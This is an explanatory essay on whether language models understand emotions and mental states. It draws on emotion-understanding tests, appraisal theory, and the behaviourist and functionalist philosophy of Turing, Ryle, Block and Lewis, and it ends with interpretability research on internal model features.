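# Whether language models that match patterns in psychological text understand emotions and mental states

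## What the question asks

Developers train language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to predict the next piece of a text and then to act as assistants. These models answer questions about feelings, beliefs and motives well, having learned from text in which people describe, explain and act on them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this amounts to understanding emotions and mental states or only to reproducing what people have written. They disagree partly about how wide a range of questions the models can answer well and what happens inside a model when it does so, and partly about what a system must have to count as "understanding".

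The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding is a multiple-choice test for people, which MacCann (2006) derived from a psychological theory of emotion in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*. In one of its 42 items, an unpleasant supervisor leaves the workplace of a man named Alfonso. Test-takers choose whether he most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness, and the right answer is relief. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave this test and four others to six language models, which outscored the average human test-taker.

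Suppose a model picks "relief". We would readily give a human test-taker credit for this answer, because a person who gets this item right can nearly always make related judgements too. They can guess that Alfonso won't weep at the farewell party, see why he might hide his good mood from colleagues who liked the supervisor, and revise their guess on hearing that the replacement is worse. We can't assume that a model has these other abilities. Different processes could produce the same answer, so someone has to find out which one did.

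### How a language model learns about feelings

Language models are trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next (Lin 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). The training procedure then calculates a penalty, which is normally −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average penalty over a vast body of text.

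Emotion enters that procedure only through the text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) lists fiction, conversations, news and forums among the training material, and points out that what people say or do next often depends on how they feel. A frustrated customer words a complaint differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. So a model that somehow represents the emotional state of the writer or character should predict better and incur a smaller penalty. This makes emotion concepts a likely product of training, but training would equally reward a simpler shortcut that lowered the penalty as much.

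The training text also includes psychology textbooks and papers, but they can only be one source of a model's psychological knowledge. A textbook contains the statement that people feel relief when something unwanted ends. A forum thread contains a woman's post saying that her boss finally quit and that she slept through the night for the first time since March. She never uses the word "relief", and no psychologist has labelled her post, yet it conveys the event, the feeling and its effect on her sleep in their usual order. Novels contain hundreds of pages of such material. Schlegel and colleagues note that models respond in line with psychological concepts although nobody explicitly trained them on the science of those concepts. All this text is richer than a textbook, but whether a model has learned anything richer from it is a separate question.

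In post-training, developers train the model on example instructions with good responses and reward it for outputs that human raters prefer. Lin stresses that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the assistant isn't a separate layer on top of an unchanged model. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character that the model writes using what it learned in pretraining. A warm manner is weak evidence of understanding, because developers reward helpful and considerate replies, and a model could learn a sympathetic tone with or without much grasp of what the user is going through.

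### Four things people call pattern matching

Critics often object that language models are only "pattern matching". The phrase can refer to at least four mechanisms, and the strength of the objection depends on which one the critic means.

The crudest form of pattern matching is verbatim recall. The full test is on the public web in a supplement titled *Assessing EI*, with the correct options in bold type. A model trained on this page often enough could answer Alfonso's item by reproducing the text. It would then deserve no credit, because its answer would give no information about how it handles any other case. How often this happens is an empirical question. Lin accepts that models can reproduce snippets of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages, but holds that most of what they produce recombines patterns from many sources. Testing any given answer for recall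 requires checking whether it appears in the training text.

A model could also answer from word statistics. "Unpleasant", "supervisor" and "leaves" may appear near "relief" more often than near "regret". A model that relied on this would not need to have memorized the item, and it would answer many new ones correctly. It would also tend to answer "relief" if the supervisor left and the work then became unpleasant, because the words are nearly the same. The pattern-matching objection is still serious for such a model, because the model isn't tracking Alfonso's situation.

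A shallow rule of thumb does better. "When something bad goes away, answer relief" gives the right answer for Alfonso. It also works for Eve, whose irritating neighbour moves to another state in a different item on the same test, and even for an item with no characters, in which an unwanted situation becomes less likely or stops. The rule fails only in cases that someone has built to break it. *EmoBench* (2024), a set of emotional test questions for language models, includes a case of this kind, in which an F normally brings disappointment but brings pride in a class whose teacher gives Fs only to the highest mark. The relief rule might also fail for Alfonso if his unpleasant supervisor were the one manager who had kept his team off the redundancy list. People rely on rules of thumb too, so finding one in a model settles less than critics tend to assume, and what matters is how many of the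 exceptions the model can handle.

Finally, a model might use an abstract concept of relief, meaning an internal representation of what relief is, with its causes, signs and effects, that applies whether the relief comes from a boss leaving, a clear biopsy or catching the last train home. Sofroniew and colleagues contrast this possibility with "shallow pattern-matching", and report finding such abstract representations in one of Anthropic's models. This model is still literally pattern matching, because the concept came from regularities in text. But calling it "mere" pattern matching is a much weaker objection, since people presumably also get many of their concepts by abstracting from regularities. A critic who wants to deny that the model understands needs a further premise, for example that the concept has no connection to the world outside text, or none to feeling.

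The same model can recall the answer for Alfonso, apply a rule for Eve and use a concept for a case that nobody has written down before. A correct answer to one item doesn't show which of these the model used.

### Stating, applying, understanding, having

A person can state a psychological fact without being able to use it. Fourteen of the test's 42 items require little more than stating such a fact. In these, the test-taker reads about a situation described in general terms, with no names or setting, or has to say when an emotion such as regret is most likely to occur. In Alfonso's item, the test-taker has to apply a fact by recognizing, without being told, that a supervisor's departure is an example of something unwanted coming to an end.

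Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023), in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, define understanding an emotion as the ability to reason about what led to it and what it implies for the person's behaviour. Recognising an emotion is a different skill, which only requires labelling a face or a sentence. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) shows that reasoning about emotions can go in many directions, using the example of a student called Amy who wants to go to the local state college, while her parents want a private one. A friend who knows her preference and sees her disappointment can infer that the state college rejected her. Another friend, who knows the result and sees her face, can infer which college she wanted. Similarly, someone who understands relief and hears that Alfonso felt it when his supervisor left can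 infer something about the supervisor. Six items in the test require this kind of inference from an emotion to its likely cause.

Understanding an emotion is different from having it. The test-taker in Sydney doesn't need to feel Alfonso's emotion to understand it, just as a therapist can understand a phobia of birds without being afraid of them. So the objection that a model feels nothing doesn't address whether it understands emotions, unless understanding a feeling depends on having had it, as some philosophers argue.

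Psychologists similarly distinguish two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is feeling something oneself in response. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of empathy in language models, used the Situational Test for the cognitive kind and self-report questionnaires for the affective kind. The questionnaires are a much weaker measure, because an item about one's own compassion has no right answer that is independent of who is taking the test, as Alfonso's item does. When a model ticks "strongly agree", it produces another piece of text of the kind that post-training encourages.

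### From events to emotions

The answer "relief" comes from appraisal theory. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event, for example as wanted, expected or under control. Appraisal theorists hold, as Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990), in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events*, put it, that such evaluations determine which emotion a person feels, and that the events do not do so by themselves. One departure can therefore please Alfonso and sadden the colleague at the next desk. Two appraisals are enough to separate four emotions, provided that the person regards the outcome as certain and as the result of circumstances:

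| What the person wants | The event fits this | The event goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| To get something pleasant | Joy | Sadness |
| To avoid something unpleasant | Relief | Distress |

Alfonso wanted less of something unpleasant and got it. Joy, the tempting wrong answer, would fit better if he had hoped for the supervisor's job and just received it.

The fuller version in Roseman (2018), in *Functions of Anger in the Emotion System*, has seven appraisals and seventeen emotions. Besides the two in the table, it matters whether the event was unexpected, whether it is certain or only possible, who or what caused it, whether the person can do anything about it, and whether a bad event is bad for its effects or in itself. Change one of these and Alfonso's emotion changes. If the departure is still a rumour, he feels hope. If his own complaint forced the supervisor out, he feels pride. (A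 pedant could object that resigning is something the supervisor does, and on Roseman's chart a welcome act by another person leads to warm feelings towards that person. The official answer only works if Alfonso takes the departure as a circumstance.)

The theory also distinguishes more sharply between using a rule of thumb and understanding. Someone using the rule infers the emotion directly from the event. A person skilled in emotion understanding, according to Mortillaro and Schlegel, infers it from the other person's likely appraisals, which in Alfonso's case are what he wanted, what he expected, and whom he holds responsible. Considering these appraisals makes it possible to get unusual cases right.

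Appraisal theory is a good but imperfect guide to emotions. The links between appraisals and emotions are probabilistic. Roseman cites a study in which the chance of anger was 0.21 when people judged an event unfair, 0.33 when they also found it unpleasant, and 0.39 when they also held others responsible. Gandhi and colleagues wrote stories that varied whether an outcome was safe and whether it was expected, and assigned relief to the outcomes that were both. In these stories, the emotion the theory assigned matched people's choices about 41 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another about 69 percent of the time.

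Researchers also disagree about what relief is. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), another set of test questions for models, requires an earlier threat that the person then avoids. Graham (2022), in *Relief in Everyday Life*, sets out an account in which relief is a comparison with how things might have gone worse, which makes it the opposite of regret. Alfonso's case doesn't clearly fit either account, because the supervisor was a daily presence more than a threat and nothing in the item suggests that Alfonso is thinking about what might have been. A model that answered "joy" would therefore have missed the theory's answer without necessarily misreading Alfonso.

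### Sally, Anne and the marble

Appraisals depend on what a person believes, which may be false. Suppose the supervisor withdrew the resignation this morning and nobody has told Alfonso. He still feels relieved. Anyone who answers from the facts rather than from Alfonso's beliefs will misjudge how he feels.

Psychologists test for this with the false-belief task, usually in the form of the Sally-Anne story. In Leslie's (2000) version, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and goes away. While she is gone, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. To work out that she will look in the basket, the child has to consider Sally's desire for the marble and her false belief about where it is. The belief has to be false because, if Ann had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by naming its actual location,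 without considering Sally's mind.

Children solve the task by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994), who traces the term "theory of mind" to Premack and Woodruff in 1978. The term means the ability to predict and explain behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. *EmoBench* includes questions with the same structure about feelings, where the right emotion depends on a character's false belief. Because the Sally story is among the most famous in psychology, a model that predicts she will look in the basket may have inferred her belief, or may be reproducing an answer that appeared many times in its training text.

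### Two meanings of "functional understanding"

Many researchers use the word "functional" to credit models with some capacity without making any claim about consciousness, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Lin uses a behavioural standard, defining functional understanding roughly as "the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks", and finds a substantial amount of it in current models while denying that they have human-like understanding. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean emotion-like behaviour driven by internal emotion concepts, without claiming that the model feels anything. Their definition requires the right kind of internal organisation to produce the behaviour.

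A model can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Two models could give the same correct answers to a million items like Alfonso's, one by using a huge number of special cases and the other by using a single concept of relief. Both would have functional understanding of relief if judged by behaviour, but only the second would if judged by organisation. A model with an excellent concept of relief could also pass on organisation but fail on behaviour, because its post-training had taught it to answer every question about feelings with advice to see a counsellor.

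So when one researcher writes that models functionally understand emotions and another denies it, they may agree on all the facts about the models. Some of the disagreement goes away once both say which standard they mean, but some remains, because a person can accept that a model has both the behaviour and the organisation and still refuse to call that understanding.

Behaviourists about understanding hold that a model understands relief if it is able and disposed to respond correctly across an open range of cases like Alfonso's, however it does so. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role between inputs, other states and outputs, look for something inside the model that plays the role the concept of relief plays in a person. Deflationists consider it a mistake to attribute any understanding to language models, because a model could match everything people have written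 about relief without grasping what they were writing about.

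## The behaviourist view that understanding is ability

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, argued for judging machines much as an examiner tests a student suspected of memorising an essay, by asking questions the student can't have prepared for. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything, from sonnets to chess problems.

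The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a lecture the year before that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that if the only way to know that something thinks is to feel oneself thinking, then nobody can know that anyone else thinks. He imagined an oral examination of the machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants that comparison. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call the machine an easy contrivance if it could keep giving answers like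 these.

Even if winning the imitation game is evidence that a machine thinks, losing proves little. Turing conceded that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose.

How much a machine proves by passing the Turing test depends on how hard the test is. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after only five minutes of questioning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program picked out the word "father" and produced a question about what else came to mind about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

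The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected in 1992 to treating the Turing test as a party game. His standard is a pen-pal who has written to us for a lifetime. We would take such a correspondent to have a mind without seeing him, and Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote just as well merely because it was a machine. *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2000) ranks the pen-pal above "toy" fragments of human ability and below a robot that can also see and act. The 42 items of the Situational Test would count as a toy fragment in this ranking.

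### Knowing how

Turing offered a reason to accept good conversation as a sign of thought. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) made the stronger claim that there is no separate, hidden thing behind the behaviour. He attacked the idea that an intelligent act is the visible effect of a second, invisible act of thinking. He traced this idea to Descartes and mocked it as "the Ghost in the Machine". For example, a boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't make the right moves doesn't know how to play. A boy who picked up the game by watching, and who makes legal moves and protests at illegal ones, does know how, even if he can't state any of the rules.

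One right move doesn't show that someone understands chess, because a drunk might make it by luck. Similarly, a parrot might squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises. Ryle's solution is to look at more behaviour. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye, we can tell whether it was skill by seeing if he can do it again when the wind strengthens and the target moves, and by listening to the advice he gives his neighbour. A skill is a disposition, like brittleness, and calling glass brittle means saying what it would do if struck. But brittleness shows in one main way, while a marksman or chess player can show skill in indefinitely many. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, compares such dispositions to a bank balance. The bank will honour your commitments up to a certain sum, pay out cash on demand and do indefinitely many other things, and you can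 know all this without knowing how it keeps track of your balance.

Ryle extended the treatment to emotions in a later chapter of *The Concept of Mind*. He sorts what people call emotions into inclinations, moods, agitations and feelings. In his view, only feelings, such as pangs and glows, are events, and the others are propensities. If he is right, someone who knows what a vain man will tend to do in many different situations knows most of what there is to know about vanity, and novels are full of that information. Relief is a harder case because it seems to involve more feeling. Ryle also did not think that understanding another person requires a theory of hidden causes or an inner simulation of that person's feelings. *What you know when you know how someone behaves* points out that he had rejected views similar to both accounts before either became popular.

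Ryle also requires that the agent still be learning. A habit repeats itself, but in an intelligent practice the agent adjusts each performance in light of earlier ones. Ryle's example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark. Language models may not meet this condition, because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them. However, a model uses the earlier part of a conversation to produce each new word, so a correction in one message can change its answer in the next. It is hard to say whether Ryle would have accepted this as learning.

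In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argues more patiently against the idea that understanding is an inner event. A man watches someone write down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just continued the series without thinking anything in particular. None of these events is the understanding, since the formula could occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it. The circumstances in which the man says "Now I understand" justify him in saying it, and what he writes next is still a criterion of whether he did understand. Wittgenstein relates "understands" to "can", and describes understanding a language as mastery of a technique.

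Wittgenstein says that nobody can state how far a pupil must continue a series before the teacher can say that he has mastered it. He imagines another pupil who learns to add two, passes tests up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that he is going on in the same way. Everything he did before 1000 was compatible with this. Similarly, a model could agree with people on every story about relief that anyone has tried and disagree with them on the next one. The same is true of any human being, but people share training and natural reactions that make such pupils rare, and nobody can assume that a model shares them.

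### Three relatives

At least three positions make behaviour decisive, and they are easily confused. Logical behaviourism is a thesis about meaning, which holds that to describe someone's mind is to describe what they do and would do. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ryle, Gilbert (1900–76)* (2017) records that others called Ryle a logical behaviourist because of his views. Block reviews why most philosophers abandoned the position for states like wanting. A man who wants an ice cream will take an offered cone only if he believes it is ice cream, so an account of wanting has to mention believing. Hilary Putnam added the example of perfect actors who feel pain but never show it. Yet Block observes that these objections are weaker when applied to intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. It is easy to imagine someone faking pain, but much harder to imagine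 a system with no intelligence that could fake intelligence perfectly whatever anyone asked.

The second position is Dennett's intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting its behaviour on that basis. Attributing these states is justified when it predicts well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Dennett's remark that a system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". They add that he excludes things like thermometers by requiring the attribution to explain more than we could by treating the thing as a physical system or an artefact. We can therefore test an attribution by comparing its predictions with those of a rival explanation. If Alfonso's pleasant supervisor left and the job became miserable, someone who thinks the model grasps relief will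 predict that it answers "sadness", while someone who thinks it follows word associations will predict "relief". If the first person's predictions are consistently more accurate in such cases, the attribution is justified.

Psychometricians tend to define a capacity by performance on a test. Block calls the crude form of this practice operationalism, and its flaw is that it rules out by definition any error in the test. If understanding emotions just means scoring well on the Situational Test, nobody can sensibly ask whether a high scorer really understands them. Careful psychologists treat a score as evidence of an ability and then check whether the test measures that ability. For emotional intelligence tests, that is a large question in its own right.

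Current claims about language models rely on some of these positions more than others. Anyone who concludes that a model has emotional intelligence because it outscored people has fallen into the psychometric habit. Lin's behavioural standard for functional understanding is closer to Ryle's view, but leaves out his thesis about what mental words mean. The philosophical defences mostly resemble Dennett's. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) start from Harnad's pen-pal and argue that if a chatbot seems to have mental states, we should ascribe them to it until we find a reason not to. They cite Dennett's criterion as one way to justify this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the criterion to an agent that had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. The agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like, and its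 many conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. Hardly anyone defends strict logical behaviourism, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set aside as unpopular.

### What Alfonso's answer needs around it

Suppose again that a model answers "relief". A behaviourist in Ryle's mould would count this as one success and then vary the case. The model would also have to respond correctly if the supervisor had been protecting Alfonso's job, if the departure were only a rumour, or if Alfonso hadn't heard that the departure was off, and when the case was reworded without changing the facts.

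The examiner would then ask follow-up questions in the style of Turing's oral examination. The examiner could ask why "joy" wouldn't do as well, and then point out that Alfonso bought a round of drinks that evening. A model that understands relief should be able to defend its answer or change it for a good reason.

The view also requires behaviour that fits what is said. Ryle describes a skater who insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. His behaviour shows his doubts. A model would do the equivalent if it said that Alfonso was relieved and then, when he asked for help with an email to a friend, drafted one mourning the loss of a mentor. Models sometimes fail to act on what they can state. For a behaviourist, such failures count directly against understanding, because there is no separate inner grasp that could make up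 for them.

A behaviourist also has to say how many failures, and of what kind, count against an ability. Ryle thought that a "modest assemblage" of varied performances was generally enough to establish a skill. Grzankowski and colleagues warn against reading too much into single failures. Some models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" and have no direct access to the letters, so the mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. The warning is fair, but a strict behaviourist can't make much use of it, because excusing the mistake requires knowing something about how the model processes text and claiming that it has an underlying competence despite the mistake. Block makes the same complaint about people who attribute unlimited abilities to humans "under idealization", since they too have begun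 theorising about mechanisms.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's main argument is that even perfect behaviour would not be enough. He grants the behaviourist a great deal, including a definition of a "sensible" reply that doesn't presuppose intelligence, and takes as his target the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. He then describes a machine that philosophers have since nicknamed Blockhead. The argument goes as follows:

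1. English has finitely many words, and people can type only so fast, so the number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything that one party types is sensible. A large and clever team could in principle list them all, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When you type a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When you reply, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.
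4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything you type for an hour, so it satisfies the definition.
5. It does nothing except look things up, and has, as Block puts it, "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

Block wrote about intelligence, but the argument also applies to understanding an emotion. Blockhead would answer "relief" for Alfonso, explain why "joy" is wrong and handle the round of drinks, because someone on the team had thought about each case and typed in a reply.

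The argument depends mainly on step 5, which a determined behaviourist could simply deny. Block supports the step with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Most of us stop calling his play intelligent when we learn this, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows good performance to mislead. Block excludes only this kind of way of producing behaviour, and does not require machines to think as we do. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms.

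A common complaint about language models is that any insight they display belongs to the people who wrote the training text. Block rejects the same complaint about machines in general. If Blockhead makes a good pun, a particular programmer thought of that pun as a reply in that conversation. By contrast, a machine that can learn and solve problems gets its abilities from its makers as children get theirs from their parents, and the abilities are still its own. By this standard, a model shows its own ability when it works out an answer to a new story, but not when it recites the published answer to Alfonso's item, as Blockhead would.

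### The size of the table

Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences in English. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

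A more compact design stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator speaks fifty sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ possibilities, the last layer of the tree holds (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, which is still far too many to store. Even if one atom could store a whole reply, the replies to the interrogator's fifth sentence would need 10⁷⁵ atoms, and the replies to the sixth would need 10⁹⁰, more than the observable universe contains.

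Even a table limited to one subject would soon grow too large. If people only ever discussed Alfonso and had just a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, storing 100-byte replies would take 10¹¹ bytes for the third turn and 10¹⁴ for the fourth. A model whose weights filled two trillion bytes would run out of room at the fourth turn. The machine in Turing's forecast had a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, too little to hold even one digit for each of Block's 10¹⁵ opening remarks, so it could not have won Turing's game with a complete table.

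### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Block answers the objection that Blockhead is a fantasy by saying that he needs the machine only to be logically possible. The behaviourist has proposed an account of what intelligence is, and one coherent counterexample refutes such an account, just as a definition of life that implied that paper clips were alive would be wrong even if nobody had ever made a paper clip. This reply seems right, though someone might still distrust intuitions about a machine larger than the universe. The intuition about Jones and the grandmasters avoids that worry because it concerns a trick that anyone could play.

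Block considers an amended behaviourist definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, meaning that the resources required don't multiply with every added step. He answers that this concedes that behaviour isn't enough, because it sets a condition on the processing inside the system. The condition is also hard to set at the right level. An economical Blockhead might meet it if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human beings might fail it if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

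Even if behaviour doesn't define understanding, it can still be a good way of detecting it in systems of limited size, because such systems can't store everything and have to compress. If each of Roseman's seven appraisals had only two possible values, there would be 2⁷ = 128 versions of Alfonso's story, and the same number for every other character. A table would need a separate entry for each version. A system that represented the seven appraisals and how they combine could handle all of them, along with stories that nobody has written yet. So when a model does well on a large number of new and varied cases, the most likely explanation is that something inside it tracks what the cases have in common. Block's argument doesn't undermine this inference, and in a way it supports it, since it shows how large a table would have to be to do as well.

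The inference is weak unless the cases are new to the model. The 42 items of the Situational Test and their answers take up so little space that a model has no need to compress them, so a perfect score is weak evidence of structure. Correct answers to unplanned follow-up questions about thousands of altered stories would be much stronger evidence.

Even then, the evidence would be for some structure, which need not be a concept of relief. Block suggests a more practical machine than Blockhead, which would combine a relatively small number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would be meant to do only as well as most people, who get bored, misread sentences and ramble. A language model might be a much better version of this hybrid, with stored passages for famous cases and thousands of overlapping rules of thumb for the rest. Such a model would fit easily into two trillion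 bytes, and its answers on most stories would match those of a model that worked from appraisals. Testers could try to tell the two apart with cases in which the rules conflict, but they would have to think of those cases first, and a model with enough rules would get many of them right too.

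## The functionalist view that understanding is internal organisation

Functionalists care whether a model reaches "relief" through thousands of rules of thumb or through one concept. They hold that a mental state's causal role includes its effects on other mental states, and two systems that behave alike can differ in those effects. A behaviourist has no reason to care about this difference as long as the model's answers remain correct.

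This avoids the trouble that behaviourists had with the man who wanted an ice cream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Blanca, who wants coffee if she is disposed to order it when someone offers it, provided she has no stronger desire to avoid it. This defines one mental state by mentioning another, which functionalists accept as long as they can define all the states together.

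### Machine states

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten):

| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

A nickel buys either a Coke or nothing, depending on the machine's state. The table completely specifies what each state is, with no information about gears or wiring. One could crudely describe state 1 as wanting a dime and state 2 as wanting a nickel, though Block adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine wants anything.

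In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a state of this general kind, in a far larger table that gives probabilities instead of certainties. His best argument is that if pain were a physical and chemical state of the brain, an octopus and a mammal would have to share that state whenever they were in pain, although their brains evolved separately. Putnam thought it much more likely that they share an organisation. If so, a machine might share it too. But he conceded that everything fits some such table under some description, so finding a table that fits a system proves very little.

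Machine tables describe emotions poorly because a machine is in only one state at a time. Alfonso can be relieved about his supervisor, hungry, and worried about his mortgage at once. Most functionalists have therefore moved to a method that David Lewis developed.

### Defining guilt without the word

Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) begins with a detective in a country house announcing that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but by the end they know what each one means, because X is whoever did the things that X does in the story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all this and nobody else did, then they occupy the three roles the story describes, and the listeners have to conclude that X is Plum.

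Lewis treats the names of mental states in the same way. His recipe is to collect the commonplaces about what causes these states and what they cause, keeping only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. These commonplaces then serve as the detective's story. For guilt, a very short version would go like this:

1. *Commonplaces:* Breaking someone's things tends to cause the belief that one has wronged them. That belief tends to cause guilt. Guilt tends to cause a wish to make amends, which tends to cause saying sorry.
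2. *The same as one statement:* T(belief, guilt, wish; breaking things, saying sorry)
3. *Variables for the mental states:* T(*x*, *y*, *z*; breaking things, saying sorry)
4. *The claim that something fills the roles:* There are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that T(*x*, *y*, *z*; breaking things, saying sorry)
5. *The definition:* A person feels guilt if and only if there are such states *x*, *y* and *z*, and the person is in *y*.

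The fourth line is a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It no longer contains the words "belief", "guilt" or "wish". Guilt is whatever occupies the place of *y*, which in people is presumably some pattern of neural activity. (Lewis himself later wrote, in *Reduction of Mind*, that he didn't know whether he was a "functionalist", because people disputed what the word meant.)

This definition is too easy to satisfy. Shame might fit it as well as guilt does, and a programmer could quickly write something with three switches that met it. Block makes the same point about pain with a machine that has artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a tape recording of "ouch". Functionalists reply that the definition needs many more commonplaces about guilt. For example, guilt eases when the injured person forgives, and it can torment someone whose offence nobody will ever discover. Functionalists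 claim that some rich enough theory of this kind leaves nothing out.

### What text can carry

If Lewis is right, common knowledge about guilt defines what guilt is. The novels and forum threads that models learn from constantly convey this knowledge, even where nobody states it, so the training text describes guilt's role. Lewis's account of meaning therefore makes much weaker the objection that a model learns only from words about guilt and so never learns what guilt is.

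Lewis's definitions only work for someone who already understands the words they leave undefined, such as "breaking" and "saying sorry". A critic who doubts that a model understands "vase" or "floor" won't be persuaded that it understands guilt just because guilt can be defined in terms of broken vases.

A system can store the description of a role without having any state that plays the role. A guest who memorises the detective's story doesn't become one of the murderers. On the functionalist view, a model that stored every commonplace about guilt wouldn't have guilt unless it also had a state that arose from its own belief that it had wronged someone and made it want to put things right.

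Understanding guilt plausibly requires only a *concept* of guilt, which has a different role from the emotion. Suppose a therapist hears that a client broke a friend's vase and hid the pieces. The concept leads her to expect the client to apologise, or perhaps to avoid the friend for a few weeks. It also lets her infer a possible offence from an unexplained bunch of flowers, and she will change her mind if she learns that the friend had asked the client to smash the vase. A functionalist can say that whatever state supports these inferences is a concept of guilt, even in someone who has never felt guilty. By contrast, a model lacks the concept if it can state that guilty people want to make amends but doesn't use that fact when it reads about the vase.

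### When an internal state represents guilt

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes what researchers would have to find inside a model to credit it with a concept. Its main example is a "feature" (a direction in the model's internal activity) that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and linked to the Golden Gate Bridge.

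The feature was sensitive to the bridge, responding to many descriptions of it in different languages and even to pictures. It was also specific, reaching its highest activity only when the bridge was present. A guilt feature would have to respond to a confession, to a man who can't meet his sister's eye, and to the same scenes in French, but much less to shame or regret. If it also responded strongly to a news report in which a jury finds a cheerful fraudster guilty, it would probably be tracking the word "guilty" rather than the emotion.

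Sensitivity and specificity show only that a feature correlates with its subject, and any model that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world. Beckmann and Queloz therefore add two conditions from recent philosophical work. The feature must help cause the model's behaviour on the subject, and the model must use the feature in a way that explains its success. Templeton and colleagues tested for causal effect by steering the feature, forcing it up or down and observing the output. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

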